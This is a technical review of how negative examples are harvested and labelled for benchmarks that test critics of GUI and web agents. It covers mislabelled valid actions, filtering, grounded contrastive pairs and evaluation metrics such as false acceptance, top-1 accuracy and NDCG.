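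Im and colleagues also write that single-path data have "up to a 66% chance of mis-penalizing a valid agent action". This is 1 − 1/2.95, the chance that an agent picking uniformly at random among 2.95 valid actions misses the recorded one. But agents and the people who make the recordings both tend to prefer the obvious route, which makes a match more likely. Even with uniform picking, the average chance would be below 66% if the number of valid actions varied between steps. If half the steps had one valid action and half had 4.9, the mean would still be 2.95, but the chance would be about 40%.

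The benchmark's results allow a rough estimate of the real rate. In its best configuration, GPT-4.1 completed 42.72% of tasks when any valid action counted and 27.36% when only the recorded one did. The average task has 8.21 steps. Let *r* be the chance that a valid choice is unrecorded. If steps are independent, (1 − *r*)^8.21 = 27.36/42.72, so *r* is about 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because completed tasks tend to be shorter than average and unrecorded choices probably cluster in certain tasks, but it is still likely to be far below 66%.

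BBBench is evidence against the mismatch rule. Its annotators found 2,264 candidates that advance the task on 591 pages, or 3.8 per page. Keeping one of these per page as the reference action and treating every other candidate as wrong would produce 17,601 negatives, of which 1,673 (nearly 10%) advance the task. Some of those are second taps on the same button. On the YouTube page, though, the annotators accepted six candidates besides the two taps on Subscribe, including the channel's menu and OpenAI's avatar.

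### The share of mislabelled actions

The figure of 10% is for a list of everything on the page. For actions sampled from a policy, the share depends on how the policy divides its probability. At a given step, let *m* be the probability that it produces the reference action, *v* the probability of a valid action that is not in the recording, and *w* the probability of a wrong action, so that *m* + *v* + *w* = 1. The harvest discards the matches. What remains has a total probability of *v* + *w*, and the share of mislabelled valid actions in it is

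*v* / (*v* + *w*).

Suppose a policy matches the recording 58% of the time, chooses another valid action 12% of the time and is wrong 30% of the time. Of the actions that differ from the recording, 12/42, or 29%, are valid but mislabelled as negatives. A better policy might match 70% of the time, choose another valid action 20% of the time and be wrong 10% of the time. It makes a third as many mistakes, but its mislabelled share is 20/30, or 67%. From 64 draws, the first policy would yield about 27 negatives, of which 8 are valid actions, and the second about 19, of which 13 are valid actions.

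In a test built from these negatives, a critic with perfect judgement would accept all the valid ones and so be scored as wrong on 29% of the first set and 67% of the second.

The match rate alone does not determine the share. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails to match the reference action at about 42% of AndroidControl's test steps, and those actions could be mostly mistakes or mostly alternatives. A stronger policy produces worse labels only if *w* falls faster than *v*, which might happen when a model becomes more competent in general. A policy that improves by imitating the same demonstrators could pick up their habits, in which case *v* would shrink too.

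MobiBench's results suggest that a stronger model gives less reliable negatives, though the effect is modest at this level of skill. GPT-4.1 chose a valid action at 81.06% of steps, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini at 75.93%. The calculation above gives a *v* of about 4% for GPT-4.1 and 3% for GPT-4.1 mini, so about 18% and 12% of their negatives, respectively, would be mislabelled. Both shares are probably too low, for the same reasons that *r* is.

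The evidence for AndroidControl is less favourable. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) re-examined its harder test set, in which agents get only the overall goal. They collected the items that three strong agents had all failed, had a language model diagnose each failure, and had experts check a large random sample of the proposed corrections. They concluded that about 30% of the test set was ambiguous, lacked valid alternatives or contained factual errors. With better matching and corrected items, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-235B rose by about 15 points to 76.5%. The old scoring had therefore marked about 38.5% of that model's actions as wrong. If all 15 points were valid actions that it had rejected, about 39% of those supposedly wrong actions (15/38.5) were mislabelled.

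That estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the gain came from rewriting instructions, which does not mean the old labels were wrong. But Leung and colleagues corrected only items that all three agents had failed, so they would have missed a valid alternative whenever one of the agents matched the recording.

Leung and colleagues also found items where the reference action was wrong. The mismatch rule then labels the demonstrator's mistake as the positive and the right action as a negative. Android in the Wild, another collection of recorded phone tasks, also has errors. Human annotators for *AMEX* (2024) rechecked part of the Android in the Wild test set and sometimes marked both the recorded action and a model's action as correct, even though the two touched different elements.

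Sun and colleagues do not report what share of their harvested negatives is valid. Having the BBBench annotators label a few hundred of them would have given a usable estimate.

### Unlabelled positives in search

Developers of search systems ran into the same problem some years earlier. MS MARCO, a collection of real search questions, has 8.8 million passages, but annotators marked only 1.1 passages per question as relevant. Training a retriever on it also requires irrelevant passages, and the obvious hard negatives are unlabeled passages that an existing retriever ranks near the top. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read some of these passages and found that 70% were relevant but had no label because the annotators had never seen them.

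Randomly chosen passages would rarely have this problem. A survey, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), explains that hard negatives are more likely to be unlabelled positives because the retriever gave them high scores. Sampling from a policy involves the same kind of selection, because the policy chooses actions that look right, often because they are correct.

Qu and colleagues dealt with this by adding a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and passage together. It predicts relevance more accurately than their retriever, which is faster but encodes the two separately. They kept a top-ranked passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder classified it as irrelevant with high confidence. The equivalent for agents would be to have a stronger judge screen the harvested actions.

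The cross-encoder was itself trained on unlabelled top-ranked passages treated as irrelevant, so it may have inherited some of the errors it was supposed to remove. According to *Condenser* (2021), this kind of filtering also takes thousands of times more computation than finding the hard negatives. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) describes two later methods that use language models, one to relabel training data and the other to judge the relevance of each candidate negative. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* describes a method that needs less computation. It avoids the hardest candidates and samples moderately similar ones, which are less likely to be positives.

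All of these filters discard valid actions, but they also discard wrong actions that they cannot confidently identify as wrong. This is a problem for a test of evaluators, because those may be exactly the kind of actions that would fool a critic. The actions that remain are easy for the filter to judge, and probably for any critic that resembles it. Filtering suits training data better, where losing some good examples does little harm.

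### Better comparisons and human labels

The cheapest repair for harvested actions is to compare them with the reference action more sensibly. Leung and colleagues replaced the distance between two clicks with a question about elements. If *p* is the sampled click, *p*\* the recorded one and *B*(*p*\*) the box around the smallest interactive element that contains *p*\*, the old rule accepts *p* when

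‖*p* − *p*\*‖ ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance that benchmarks often set to zero. The new rule accepts *p* when it lies inside *B*(*p*\*). Two taps on opposite ends of a wide button now match, and a tap on the neighbouring button does not, however close it is. GAIA's tolerance of 14% of the screen gets the second case wrong. The new rule needs a reliable list of elements, which web pages and most Android apps can supply.

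Better matching removes false differences between taps on the same element, but it doesn't help with Add to Cart, which is a separate button with a different function. Rules for known equivalents, such as the one Kim and colleagues use for clicking and typing in a search box, go a little further but only cover equivalents that someone has thought of. Listing all valid actions for each step, as MobiBench does, covers more equivalents but requires human work on every screen.

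Sun and colleagues label BBBench without using the recording. For each candidate action, an annotator first decides whether executing it would advance the user's task. An action that would advance it counts as optimal if it is on the most efficient route and suboptimal otherwise. An action that would not counts as a semantic distractor if its target belongs to the same functional category as the instruction, and as an unrelated error otherwise.

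Three annotators answer independently, each with at least three months' experience with this kind of data and practice on 50 examples. When they disagree, the team replays the action in a phone emulator and a senior annotator decides from the result. (Sun and colleagues also mention a majority vote, but if every disagreement leads to a replay, a vote is never needed.) Annotators judge progress directly, and the procedure uses execution where human judgement is least reliable, so BBBench's labels deserve much more trust than those of BBCritic's training data.

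If all three annotators make the same mistake about a candidate, the team does not replay it. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed or how many candidates the team replayed, so it is hard to tell how much of the benchmark was checked by execution. Execution also cannot show whether clearing a search bar belongs to the same "functional category" as subscribing to a channel, so the boundary between distractors and unrelated errors depends entirely on the annotators' judgment of what is related.

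### Labels from what the action does

In *R2-WAM*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) labelled robot actions by execution on a larger scale. They took 500 situations from 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and sampled four actions in each from a policy, 2,000 in total. Each action was a sequence of 32 movements. For each situation, they executed the four sampled actions and the expert's action from the same restored starting point. A separate model, trained to estimate how far a task has advanced between two moments, scored the outcomes. An action counted as negative if it scored below the expert's by more than a chosen margin.

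Margins of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 gave 1,468, 1,129 and 755 negatives, respectively. A strict mismatch rule would have labelled practically all 2,000 as negative, because two sequences of 32 movements almost never coincide. Judged by execution, between 27% and 62% of those labels would have been wrong, depending on the margin. Because progress is a matter of degree, executing the actions does not determine which margin to use.

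A negative label also means only that a learned scorer rated the action as achieving less than the expert's, not that the action was wrong. A slow but valid action can score too low, so an equivalent of Add to Cart might be labeled negative. Xu and colleagues note that the labels do not measure whether the task succeeded.

Xu and colleagues used the executed outcomes only to check a method that doesn't require executing the actions. In this method, a video model predicts what each action would do, and the same scorer rates the prediction. At a margin of 0.08, 69.8% of the actions it marked as negative were also negative when executed, compared with 38% expected from picking actions at random. It found about half of the true negatives. Xu and colleagues then trained the robot's policy to avoid the marked actions, and the policy succeeded in 93.8% of trials in uncluttered scenes. Training on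 demonstrations alone gave 91.9%, and treating every sampled action as a negative gave 86.8%. Indiscriminate negatives were therefore worse for this policy than using no negatives, although a critic might respond to them differently.

A phone is harder to reset than a simulated robot, because restoring an emulator to an earlier state does not unsend a delivered message or cancel an order on a shop's server. Executing a single tap also produces only the next screen, and someone still has to judge whether that screen is closer to the goal.

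Estimating *Q* would avoid that judgement, because an agent would continue from each action to the end of the task and a script would check the result. But with eight continuations for each of the roughly 25 negatives at BBCritic's 190,072 steps, the agent would have to complete about 38 million runs. The results would also apply only to that agent. The procedure is practical for a test of a few hundred steps, at least in apps whose state can be restored and checked.

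### Four hard cases

The three meanings differ most for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In each case below, the demonstrator took the direct route.

| Action | Differs from the reference action? | Leads to failure? | Makes no progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour: Add to Cart instead of Buy Now | yes | unlikely | no, it makes progress |
| Exploratory click: User Reviews when looking for specifications | yes | unlikely | depends on what the reviews contain |
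| Harmless but useless: clearing the search bar when the task is to subscribe | yes | only if steps run out | yes |
| Irreversible: Delete when the task is to rename a file | yes | yes, once confirmed | yes |

The detour shows that progress is harder to define than it seems. The test in BBBench's guidelines is whether an action brings the agent "measurably closer to the goal state", and the natural measure is the number of steps left. Suppose that buying the sweater takes two taps from the product page, Buy Now and then Pay. After Add to Cart, the agent needs three taps, to open the cart, check out and pay. By that measure Add to Cart moves the agent further away, but BBBench counts it as progress. It fits the label better to say that an action makes progress if some sensible route to the goal uses its result. Add to Cart then counts because the agent will go on to buy the sweater in the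 cart, while clearing the search bar doesn't help an agent that only has to tap Subscribe.

Sun and colleagues discuss an exploratory click that opens User Reviews instead of the Specifications tab when the user wants a product's specifications. They describe such attempts as "exploratory yet valid" and object to training that punishes them like genuine errors, but their mismatch rule would still harvest this click as a negative. The annotators' first question doesn't settle whether the click was wrong, because a replay reveals what the reviews contain, whereas a critic must score the click beforehand. If the page had no Specifications tab, opening the reviews might be the best available guess, and a critic that approved it would have judged well even if the reviews turned out to be useless. The agent would also have made progress by learning where not to look, although the app's state would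 not show it.

Clearing the search bar adds one step. If we judge an action by whether it makes the task fail, this one is hardly wrong, and an agent could still pass a live test such as AndroidWorld if it finished within the step limit. MobiBench is stricter and counts a task as failed after a single invalid action. A critic that approves harmless clicks could therefore score badly on a test of single actions while barely lowering the success rate of the agent it supervises.

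Tapping Delete on a file that the agent should rename, as in the example from Wanyan and colleagues, is wrong in every sense, although many apps ask for confirmation first. But BBBench's four levels don't account for how much damage an action does. Delete is a file operation, like Rename, so the guidelines would presumably class it as a semantic distractor. Back would probably count as an unrelated error, which is one level lower. A critic would therefore lose credit for preferring Back to Delete, even though Back is harmless and any careful user would prefer it.

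## When a wrong action is really plausible

A wrong action is a useful test only if a critic might mistake it for a right one. Sun and colleagues expect rollouts to supply such actions, which they describe as "plausible actions that a capable policy would actually attempt". This expectation is partly justified, since a model actually made these errors and agents that use the same policy will make them again. But an attempt shows only that one model gave the action some probability. The model here is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gets about half of the recorded steps wrong, so some of its attempts may be obviously wrong to a critic.

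### Plausible to whom?

An action is plausible to the policy that generates it if the policy gives it a substantial probability. It is plausible to an evaluator if the evaluator scores it close to a right action, and to a person if someone who knew the task would find it reasonable to try. A policy can give a high probability to an action that most evaluators and people would reject at once.

A single appearance in a harvest doesn't show that a wrong action is plausible even to the generator, because 64 samples can also include rare actions. The harvest therefore contains both stray slips and regular mistakes, and Sun and colleagues give both the same label. Counting repeats would separate them, because a policy that makes the same mistake in 20 of 64 samples is clearly prone to it.

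The model being evaluated is often related to the model that generated the test runs. BBCritic is a retrained Qwen2.5-VL, and its larger version has the same base model as the policy that produced its negatives. For Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues used different models to generate and label the runs, but two of the generators, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, were also tested as judges. A related judge may have the same weakness that led to a mistake, or it may recognise patterns typical of its own output. Either way, its score is a poor guide to how an unrelated judge would do on the same runs.

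BBBench's "semantic distractor" label is the closest thing to a measurement of how plausible a wrong action seems to people. It captures only whether an action is related to the task, which is weaker than being tempting. Still, breaking the labels down by source would show whether rollouts yield a larger share of distractors than the parser does, which would be an easy test of Sun and colleagues' claim.

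### Missing the button

Suppose a policy correctly selects Buy Now as the button to tap but outputs coordinates that are slightly too low. The tap might land on blank space or on the size chart. The only error is in the location, but the harvest would include both taps as semantic hard negatives. A critic has only the tap's location to judge, so a tap on blank space is easy to reject, while one on the size chart looks deliberate.

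To judge a tap, the critic has to know where it would land. Sun and colleagues draw a red circle with a radius of 25 pixels around the target of each click, so that the critic does not have to locate the target as well as judge it. A critic that receives only coordinates might approve a bad tap because it has matched them to the wrong button. Without the circle, the same negative therefore also tests whether the critic can locate the target.

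Many web agents work from a text outline of the page and refer to each element by an identifier. They can name an element that does not exist, a mistake that has no exact counterpart on a screenshot. A short program can catch this by looking up the identifier.

Agents can also choose the wrong type of action. Typing into a link is impossible, so a critic can reject it without knowing the task. But whether to keep scrolling or click something already visible may be the hardest decision on the page, so a wrong action is not always easy to reject just because its type differs from the correct one.

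### Real elements and matching action types

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic of the same name for web agents. The critic compares two actions, writes out its reasons and picks one. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines WebArbiter's training data for what it calls grounded minimal contrastive pairs, in which the right and wrong actions have the same type and both target elements that exist on the current page. A click on Buy Now could be paired this way with a click on the cart icon, but not with a scroll or a click on an invented button.

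Only 24.19% of the pairs qualified. Peng and colleagues report that most of the others refer to a missing element or mix action types, so a critic could often pick the right action without understanding the task. They do not report how many pairs have each defect.

Zhang and colleagues blame the low share on sampling wrong actions from several policies. But they took their training pairs from the WebPRM Collection, the training set introduced in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, for which GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write actions that differ from the right one. That instruction may be partly responsible for the low share, in which case the figure is weak evidence about ordinary rollouts.

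Peng and colleagues' own method, SurfPRM, finds wrong actions without sampling from a policy. It builds a graph of each website from 854 successful demonstrations on 50 sites. Every interactive element becomes a node. Identifiers change when a page reloads, so the program recognises an element by its role, label, contents and position on the page. It links an element to the interactive element that contains it, such as a menu to one of its options, and to the element that a demonstrator used next. For each demonstrated step, six rules then use the graph to propose other elements on the same page:

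| Rule | What it selects | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textually near, graph-distant | an element with a similar label, more than four links away or unconnected | the 1984 film *Dune* instead of the 2021 one on Rotten Tomatoes | 5,022 |
| Away from goal | an element farther from the task's final element than the right one is | a promotion on Micro Center instead of the search button | 4,020 |
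| Act too early | an element that the demonstrator used up to five interactions later | submitting an Amazon search before typing anything | 304 |
| Structurally near | an element a few containment links away | 25 February instead of 28 January in JetBlue's calendar | 223 |
| Repeat past | an element that the demonstrator used up to five interactions earlier | hovering over the same SoundCloud artist again | 166 |
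| Create a cycle | an element that leads back to a recently used one | IMDb's home logo while search suggestions are open | 86 |

This raises the share of grounded minimal pairs to 74.60%. Every wrong action targets a real element, but in the remaining pairs, either the right action has no target on the page, as with scrolling or answering the user, or the two elements call for different action types.

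A real element is not always tempting, though. Two of the six rules supply 92% of the pairs, and their examples differ greatly in quality. The link to the older *Dune* is an excellent semantic hard negative because it has the right title but leads to the wrong film. The Micro Center promotion is more like the shoe banner on the sweater page, which is clickable but unrelated to the task. Both form grounded minimal pairs with the right action because the definition restricts only the form of the two actions, not their meaning.

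The graph also has only 8,271 links among 116,182 elements, so at least 86% of the elements have no link. Peng and colleagues' "away from goal" rule treats an unconnected element as infinitely far from the goal and therefore eligible, so it could select most of the elements on a page. For the same reason, the distance condition in the "textually near" rule probably excludes few elements, so selection depends mostly on how similar the labels are.

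All six rules exclude the right element, so they never produce an action that types the wrong text into the right box. Only 68 of the 9,821 wrong actions involve typing.

There is also no evidence that an agent would make these particular mistakes. Rollouts provide that evidence, though they may contain invented elements. SurfPRM guarantees that the elements are real but does not test whether agents would be drawn to them. Peng and colleagues could have checked this by computing the probability that some policy gives to each proposed action.

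### A lenient filter

Some of the actions proposed as wrong will be valid, so Peng and colleagues have a stronger teacher model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare the two actions in each pair. If the teacher picks the action labeled wrong, the system repeats the comparison, and it drops the pair if the teacher contradicts the label in all five attempts. Of 10,000 pairs, 9,528 passed on the first attempt and 293 on a later one, for a final pass rate of 98.21%. The system dropped the other 179.

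The share of negatives that are actually wrong may be lower than 98%, because the filter can miss plausible ones. If the teacher prefers the supposedly wrong action with probability *q* on each attempt, the filter drops the pair with probability *q*⁵. When the teacher finds the two actions equally good, *q* is 0.5 and the filter drops the pair only 3% of the time. At *q* = 0.8, it still keeps the pair 67% of the time. The teacher runs at a low temperature, which makes its answers more consistent, so pairs with a middling *q* may be uncommon.

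The filter also misses some valid actions because it only asks the teacher to compare them. The teacher would rank Add to Cart below Buy Now, so the filter would keep Add to Cart as a negative even though it advances the task. This does no harm when training a critic to compare actions, because Buy Now is better. But in a test that asks whether each action is acceptable, the negative label would be wrong.

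Peng and colleagues got a better idea of the labels' accuracy by manually auditing 100 randomly chosen pairs from each data set. They found 12 valid alternatives in SurfPRM's data and 30 in WebArbiter's. If 12% holds throughout, SurfPRM's data contain nearly 1,200 valid actions labelled as inferior, more than six times as many pairs as the filter removed. The sample is small, though, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 20%. Peng and colleagues also do not report how many people did the audit or whether they knew which data set each pair came from. Even so, WebArbiter's uncomfortably high 30% is a rare direct estimate of the mislabelled share, *v*/(*v* + *w*).

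The teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the demonstrated action on its first attempt in 95.3% of pairs, so most of SurfPRM's negatives were not hard for it. GPT-5 is right on about 82% of the pairs in WebPRMBench, Zhang and colleagues' test set. This comparison is loose because the judges and labels differ, but the teacher should have made more mistakes if the negatives were highly deceptive.

### Does training on these pairs help?

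Peng and colleagues trained six small Qwen models on SurfPRM's 9,821 pairs and, separately, on *WebArbiter*'s 9,642 examples. They tested the resulting critics on the three parts of WebPRMBench that do not overlap with the training websites. Each step in the test has one right action and four wrong ones, and the critic compares the right action with each wrong one.

All six models did better with SurfPRM's data, by 1.8 to 6.5 points on average when the three parts are weighted equally. But one part, AssistantBench, has only 30 of the 443 steps. If every step counts equally, the gains range from 1.7 to 3.6 points.

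For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, Peng and colleagues also tried a version of SurfPRM without the graph, which takes its wrong actions from the current page alone:

| Training data | Grounded minimal pairs | Accuracy, average of three parts | Accuracy, steps weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.5% | 70.1% |
| WebArbiter | 24% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| SurfPRM without the graph | 76% | 75.5% | 77.5% |
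| SurfPRM | 75% | 80.7% | 78.8% |

Tripling the share of grounded minimal pairs without using the graph improved on WebArbiter's data by only about 1.5 points, and some of that gain may come from other differences between the two sets, such as explanations written by different teachers. The choice of wrong element therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the pair is grounded and minimal. But the evidence for the graph is mixed. Nearly all of its advantage in the three-part average comes from AssistantBench, and on WebArena, with 201 steps, the version without the graph did better, 84.5% to 81.6%.

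Peng and colleagues also trained the model on sets in which 40% and 60% of the pairs were grounded and minimal, and its average accuracy rose steadily with that share. This seems to be good evidence that the larger share caused the improvement, unless they made the intermediate sets by mixing WebArbiter's pairs with SurfPRM's. In that case, the proportion of wrong actions chosen with the graph also rose, and that may have caused the improvement instead.

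One result suggests that pairs outside the grounded minimal part of the test are not easy to judge. When Peng and colleagues split the test, the critic trained on SurfPRM's data ranked the right action first in 71.5% of cases in the grounded minimal part and about 51% in the rest. If shallow cues were enough to reject the wrong actions in the rest, the critic should have done better there. Zhang and colleagues had already filtered invalid actions out of the test, so most cases outside the grounded minimal part probably involve different types of action, and choosing between a scroll and a click can be difficult. The two parts may also differ in other ways, such as the number of comparisons per step.

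The better scores carried over to live tasks. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, GPT-4o proposed five actions per step. The average success rate was 46.1% with the critic trained on SurfPRM's data and 38.2% with the one trained on WebArbiter's. With GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions, the rates were 36.3% and 32.9%.

### Taking away the screenshot

A benchmark can test for shallow cues by showing an evaluator the candidate actions without the screenshot or without the instruction. The evaluator should then do no better than chance, which is 50% with two actions and 20% with five. A higher score means that the answer is partly predictable from the remaining information. Some of that predictability may be harmless, since people press Search more often than they open a privacy policy, whatever their task. An evaluator with full information then has to beat this higher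 score, not just chance.

Earlier benchmarks for vision-language models failed this control. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model must choose between an image's real caption and an altered one. Many alterations followed simple rules, such as swapping two words, which can turn "a horse eating grass" into "grass eating a horse". Models that saw only the text outperformed the best vision-language models, because the real caption was usually the more sensible or fluent sentence. Hsieh and colleagues then had a language model write more natural alternatives and selected among them to give text-only models as little advantage as possible.

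Neither Sun and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report a blind control. BBBench probably has some cues of this kind, since the candidates on its YouTube page include typing an empty string and opening an app without naming one, which are unlikely to be right for any task. Wang and colleagues discard edited runs whose length or formatting would make a pair trivial. This should help, but only a blind judge could show whether any cues are left.

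The counts that Peng and colleagues give for SurfPRM's training data allow a rough estimate of how well a judge could score without seeing the page or the instruction. Their rules never propose scrolling, going back or answering the user as the wrong action, but one of these page-level actions is the right one in 16.6% of the pairs. A judge that always chose the page-level action would get all of those pairs right. In another 9.1%, both actions target elements but have different types, and the right action is usually the one that is not a click. Always choosing the non-click action would be correct for at least 760 of about 910 such pairs. A judge that used both shortcuts and guessed on all the other pairs would score about 61%. A critic trained on the data could learn the same shortcuts and come to favour scrolling regardless of the page or the instruction.

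Reasoning text shown with an action can sway a judge as well, so Peng and colleagues leave it out.

### Do stronger policies make more convincing mistakes?

Sun and colleagues state that weaker policies give easier negatives, but they collected negatives from only one policy and have no experiment to support this. Their comparison of rollouts with the parser's highest-scoring negatives varies the source of the negatives, not the strength of the policy. HellaSwag offers some indirect support, because its wrong endings came from a better text generator than SWAG's and were harder for models. However, HellaSwag also changed the filter, so the better generator may not fully explain the added difficulty.

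The claim is reasonable, since a strong policy will rarely tap the shoe banner. But a strong policy also makes its mistakes at different steps than a weak one. If it fails mainly on confusing pages, its negatives may be hard because of the pages, and a weak policy's mistakes on the same pages might be just as hard.

Mislabelled valid actions complicate the comparison further. They can make up a larger share of a stronger policy's negatives, and a good critic will accept them. Without human checks, critics would appear to wrongly accept more of the stronger policy's negatives, even if its real mistakes were no more convincing. A fair experiment would sample actions from several policies at the same steps, have people remove the valid ones, and compare how the same critics score the rest.

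### Grading difficulty in advance

In *CWM*, Banerjee (2026) assigned difficulty levels to negatives before testing them. The scorer has to rank a valid action above invalid ones in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. Easy negatives are actions that silently do nothing, such as pushing an immovable object. Medium negatives are actions that the simulation explicitly rejects, for example with "you can't eat that". Hard negatives are actions that suit a different task, such as heating water when the task requires cooling it. The hardest negatives change one word of the right action, such as "cool the water" instead of "heat the water".

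The difficulty grades did not match the accuracy of an untuned language model. Qwen2.5-7B ranked the right action first in 68.9% of the questions with medium negatives but 86.0% of those with hard ones. Random scoring reached 28.9% and 24.8%, so the number of candidates does not explain the gap. After Banerjee trained the model on the easy, medium and hard types, its accuracy followed the grades, at 97.8% for medium, 95.4% for hard and 93.2% for one-word changes.

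On the one-word changes, the untuned model scored 48.6%, about what guessing would give, which suggests that it could not tell the two actions apart. The average ranks in the results are exactly what two candidates per question would give, so the expected score from guessing is 50%. Random scoring got 59.5%, but that was luck on a set of 74 questions. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't support Banerjee's conclusion that surface similarity actively misled the model.

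A wrong action made by changing one word is worded much like the right one, but an agent trying to boil water would hardly ever propose cooling it. It would be more likely to heat the wrong container, a mistake that might take more words to describe and still be harder for a critic to catch.

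## How to measure whether an evaluator is fooled

A critic can accept a wrong action, score it above a right one, or rank it first. These are different failures, and a critic can do well on a measure of one and badly on a measure of another. Suppose a critic scores four actions on the sweater page from 0 to 10 and accepts any that score above 5. It gives Buy Now a 9, the cart icon a 7, Add to Cart a 6 and Back a 1. It has accepted a wrong action, the cart icon, and scored it above a right one, Add to Cart. But it ranked Buy Now first, so an agent that uses best-of-*N* selection would still tap Buy Now. An agent that proposed only the cart icon and used the critic as a veto would open an empty cart.

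### Accepting a wrong action

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong actions that an evaluator accepts:

false acceptance rate = wrong actions accepted / all wrong actions.

Many benchmarks instead report specificity, the share of wrong actions rejected, which equals one minus the false acceptance rate. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports it on CUARewardBench, a test built from desktop runs by seven agents. It also reports recall, the share of right actions accepted, and precision, the share of accepted actions that are right.

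Precision depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong actions in the test. A critic that accepts 90% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 90% if the test has equal numbers of both. On BBBench, where 2,264 candidates advance the task and 15,928 do not, the same critic would accept about 2,038 right actions and 1,593 wrong ones, for a precision of 56%. Its false acceptance rate would be 10% on both tests.

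An evaluator can have high overall accuracy and still accept most errors. *PRMBench* (2025) tests models that judge the individual steps of mathematical solutions. One of them, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, has an accuracy of 86.1%. It judges 95.2% of the right steps correctly but only 13.4% of the wrong ones, so it accepts about 87% of the errors. These figures imply that about 89% of the steps are right, so a model that accepted every step would have had higher accuracy.

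GAIA's critic is 83.2% accurate on its own test set. If the actions in that set are half right and half wrong, as in the training data of Wang and colleagues, the critic's false acceptance rate could be anything from zero to 34%, depending on how many of its errors were accepting wrong actions rather than rejecting right ones.

Some critics have no false acceptance rate because they don't accept or reject individual actions. The critics that Peng and colleagues train only compare two actions. This avoids the need for scores that are comparable across pages, but the critics have to pick one action even when both are wrong. BBCritic produces a score but no verdict, so it would need a cut-off before it could accept or reject anything. BBBench's results do not include a false acceptance rate for any model.

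### Preferring a wrong action to a right one

Pairwise preference accuracy (PPA) needs no cut-off. For two levels *U* and *V*, with *U* the better one, Sun and colleagues take every pair of actions *u* from *U* and *v* from *V* on the same page and average

1 if *s*(*u*) > *s*(*v*), ½ if *s*(*u*) = *s*(*v*), and 0 otherwise,

where *s* is the critic's score. Guessing gives 50%.

Averaging over pairs gives some pages much more weight than others. The YouTube page has six suboptimal actions and four distractors, which form 24 pairs, while a page with one of each has only one. A page with no suboptimal action contributes nothing to the comparison of suboptimal actions with distractors.

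For best-of-*N* selection, the critic has to score a right action above all the wrong ones. The share of steps at which it does so is its top-1 accuracy, also called best-of-*N* accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report top-1 and pairwise accuracy for WebPRMBench, which has four wrong actions per step, and *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses the same two measures.

GPT-5 judges 82.1% of pairs correctly and ranks the right action first at 65.5% of steps (its top-1 accuracy). With the same accuracy on pairs, its top-1 accuracy could have been as low as 28.5%, if it had misjudged at most one pair per step, or as high as 82.1%, if it had misjudged all four pairs whenever it misjudged any. The actual result is closer to the upper end, so its mistakes cluster at certain steps. Which model is the better judge also depends on the measure. GPT-4o-mini does slightly better than GPT-5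 on pairs, at 82.6%, but its top-1 accuracy is only 56.9%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-*N* accuracy separates models better than pairwise accuracy because it spreads their scores 1.5 to 2.5 times as widely, depending on the websites. Part of that extra spread comes from the arithmetic of combining comparisons. If a critic's four comparisons at a step were independent, pairwise accuracies of 80% and 85% would become best-of-*N* accuracies of 41% and 52%, which more than doubles the gap without adding any information. Best-of-*N* accuracy is, however, closer to what an agent needs.

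This measure is slightly too strict for critics that compare two actions at a time. In live use, Zhang and colleagues run a knockout tournament among five candidates, and the right action can win without being compared with the one wrong action the critic would have preferred.

An agent also needs the critic to be right many times in a row. Kim and colleagues therefore report how often a critic ranks the right action first at every step of a run. On the WebArena part of WebRewardBench, their larger critic ranks the right action first at 95.7% of individual steps, but it does so at every step in only 85.0% of runs, and these runs are short.

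### Scoring the whole ranking

Top-1 accuracy treats second place and last place as equally bad. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit:

MRR = (1/*n*) Σ 1/rankᵢ,

where rankᵢ is the position of the right action at step *i* and *n* is the number of steps. First place earns 1, second place ½ and fifth place ⅕. With five candidates, a random order gives an average of 0.457, so an MRR of 0.5 is barely better than guessing.

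Both measures assume a single right action. BBBench has several right actions on many pages and four levels of quality, so Sun and colleagues use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search engines. Each action earns a gain that depends on its level, and the measure discounts gains further down the ranking:

DCG = Σ (2^ℓ(*r*) − 1) / log₂(*r* + 1),

where ℓ(*r*) is the level of the action at rank *r*, from 3 for optimal to 0 for an unrelated error. The gains are therefore 7, 3, 1 and 0. NDCG divides this sum by the sum for a perfect order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. NDCG@8 counts only the first eight ranks.

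On a page with one optimal action, one suboptimal action and one semantic distractor, the possible mistakes include these:

| Order of the three actions | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| optimal, suboptimal, distractor | 7 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 9.393 | 1 |
| optimal, distractor, suboptimal | 7 + 1/1.585 + 3/2 = 9.131 | 0.972 |
| suboptimal, optimal, distractor | 3 + 7/1.585 + 1/2 = 7.917 | 0.843 |
| distractor, optimal, suboptimal | 1 + 7/1.585 + 3/2 = 6.917 | 0.736 |

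An evaluator loses 0.028 for scoring the distractor above the suboptimal action. Sun and colleagues consider this boundary, between making progress and making none, the hardest to judge. The evaluator loses more than five times as much for scoring the suboptimal action above the optimal one, a mistake that would send the agent on a small detour.

This makes some sense, because the order of the other actions doesn't matter if the agent can choose the optimal one. But a policy does not always propose the optimal action, and when it doesn't, what the agent does depends on that order.

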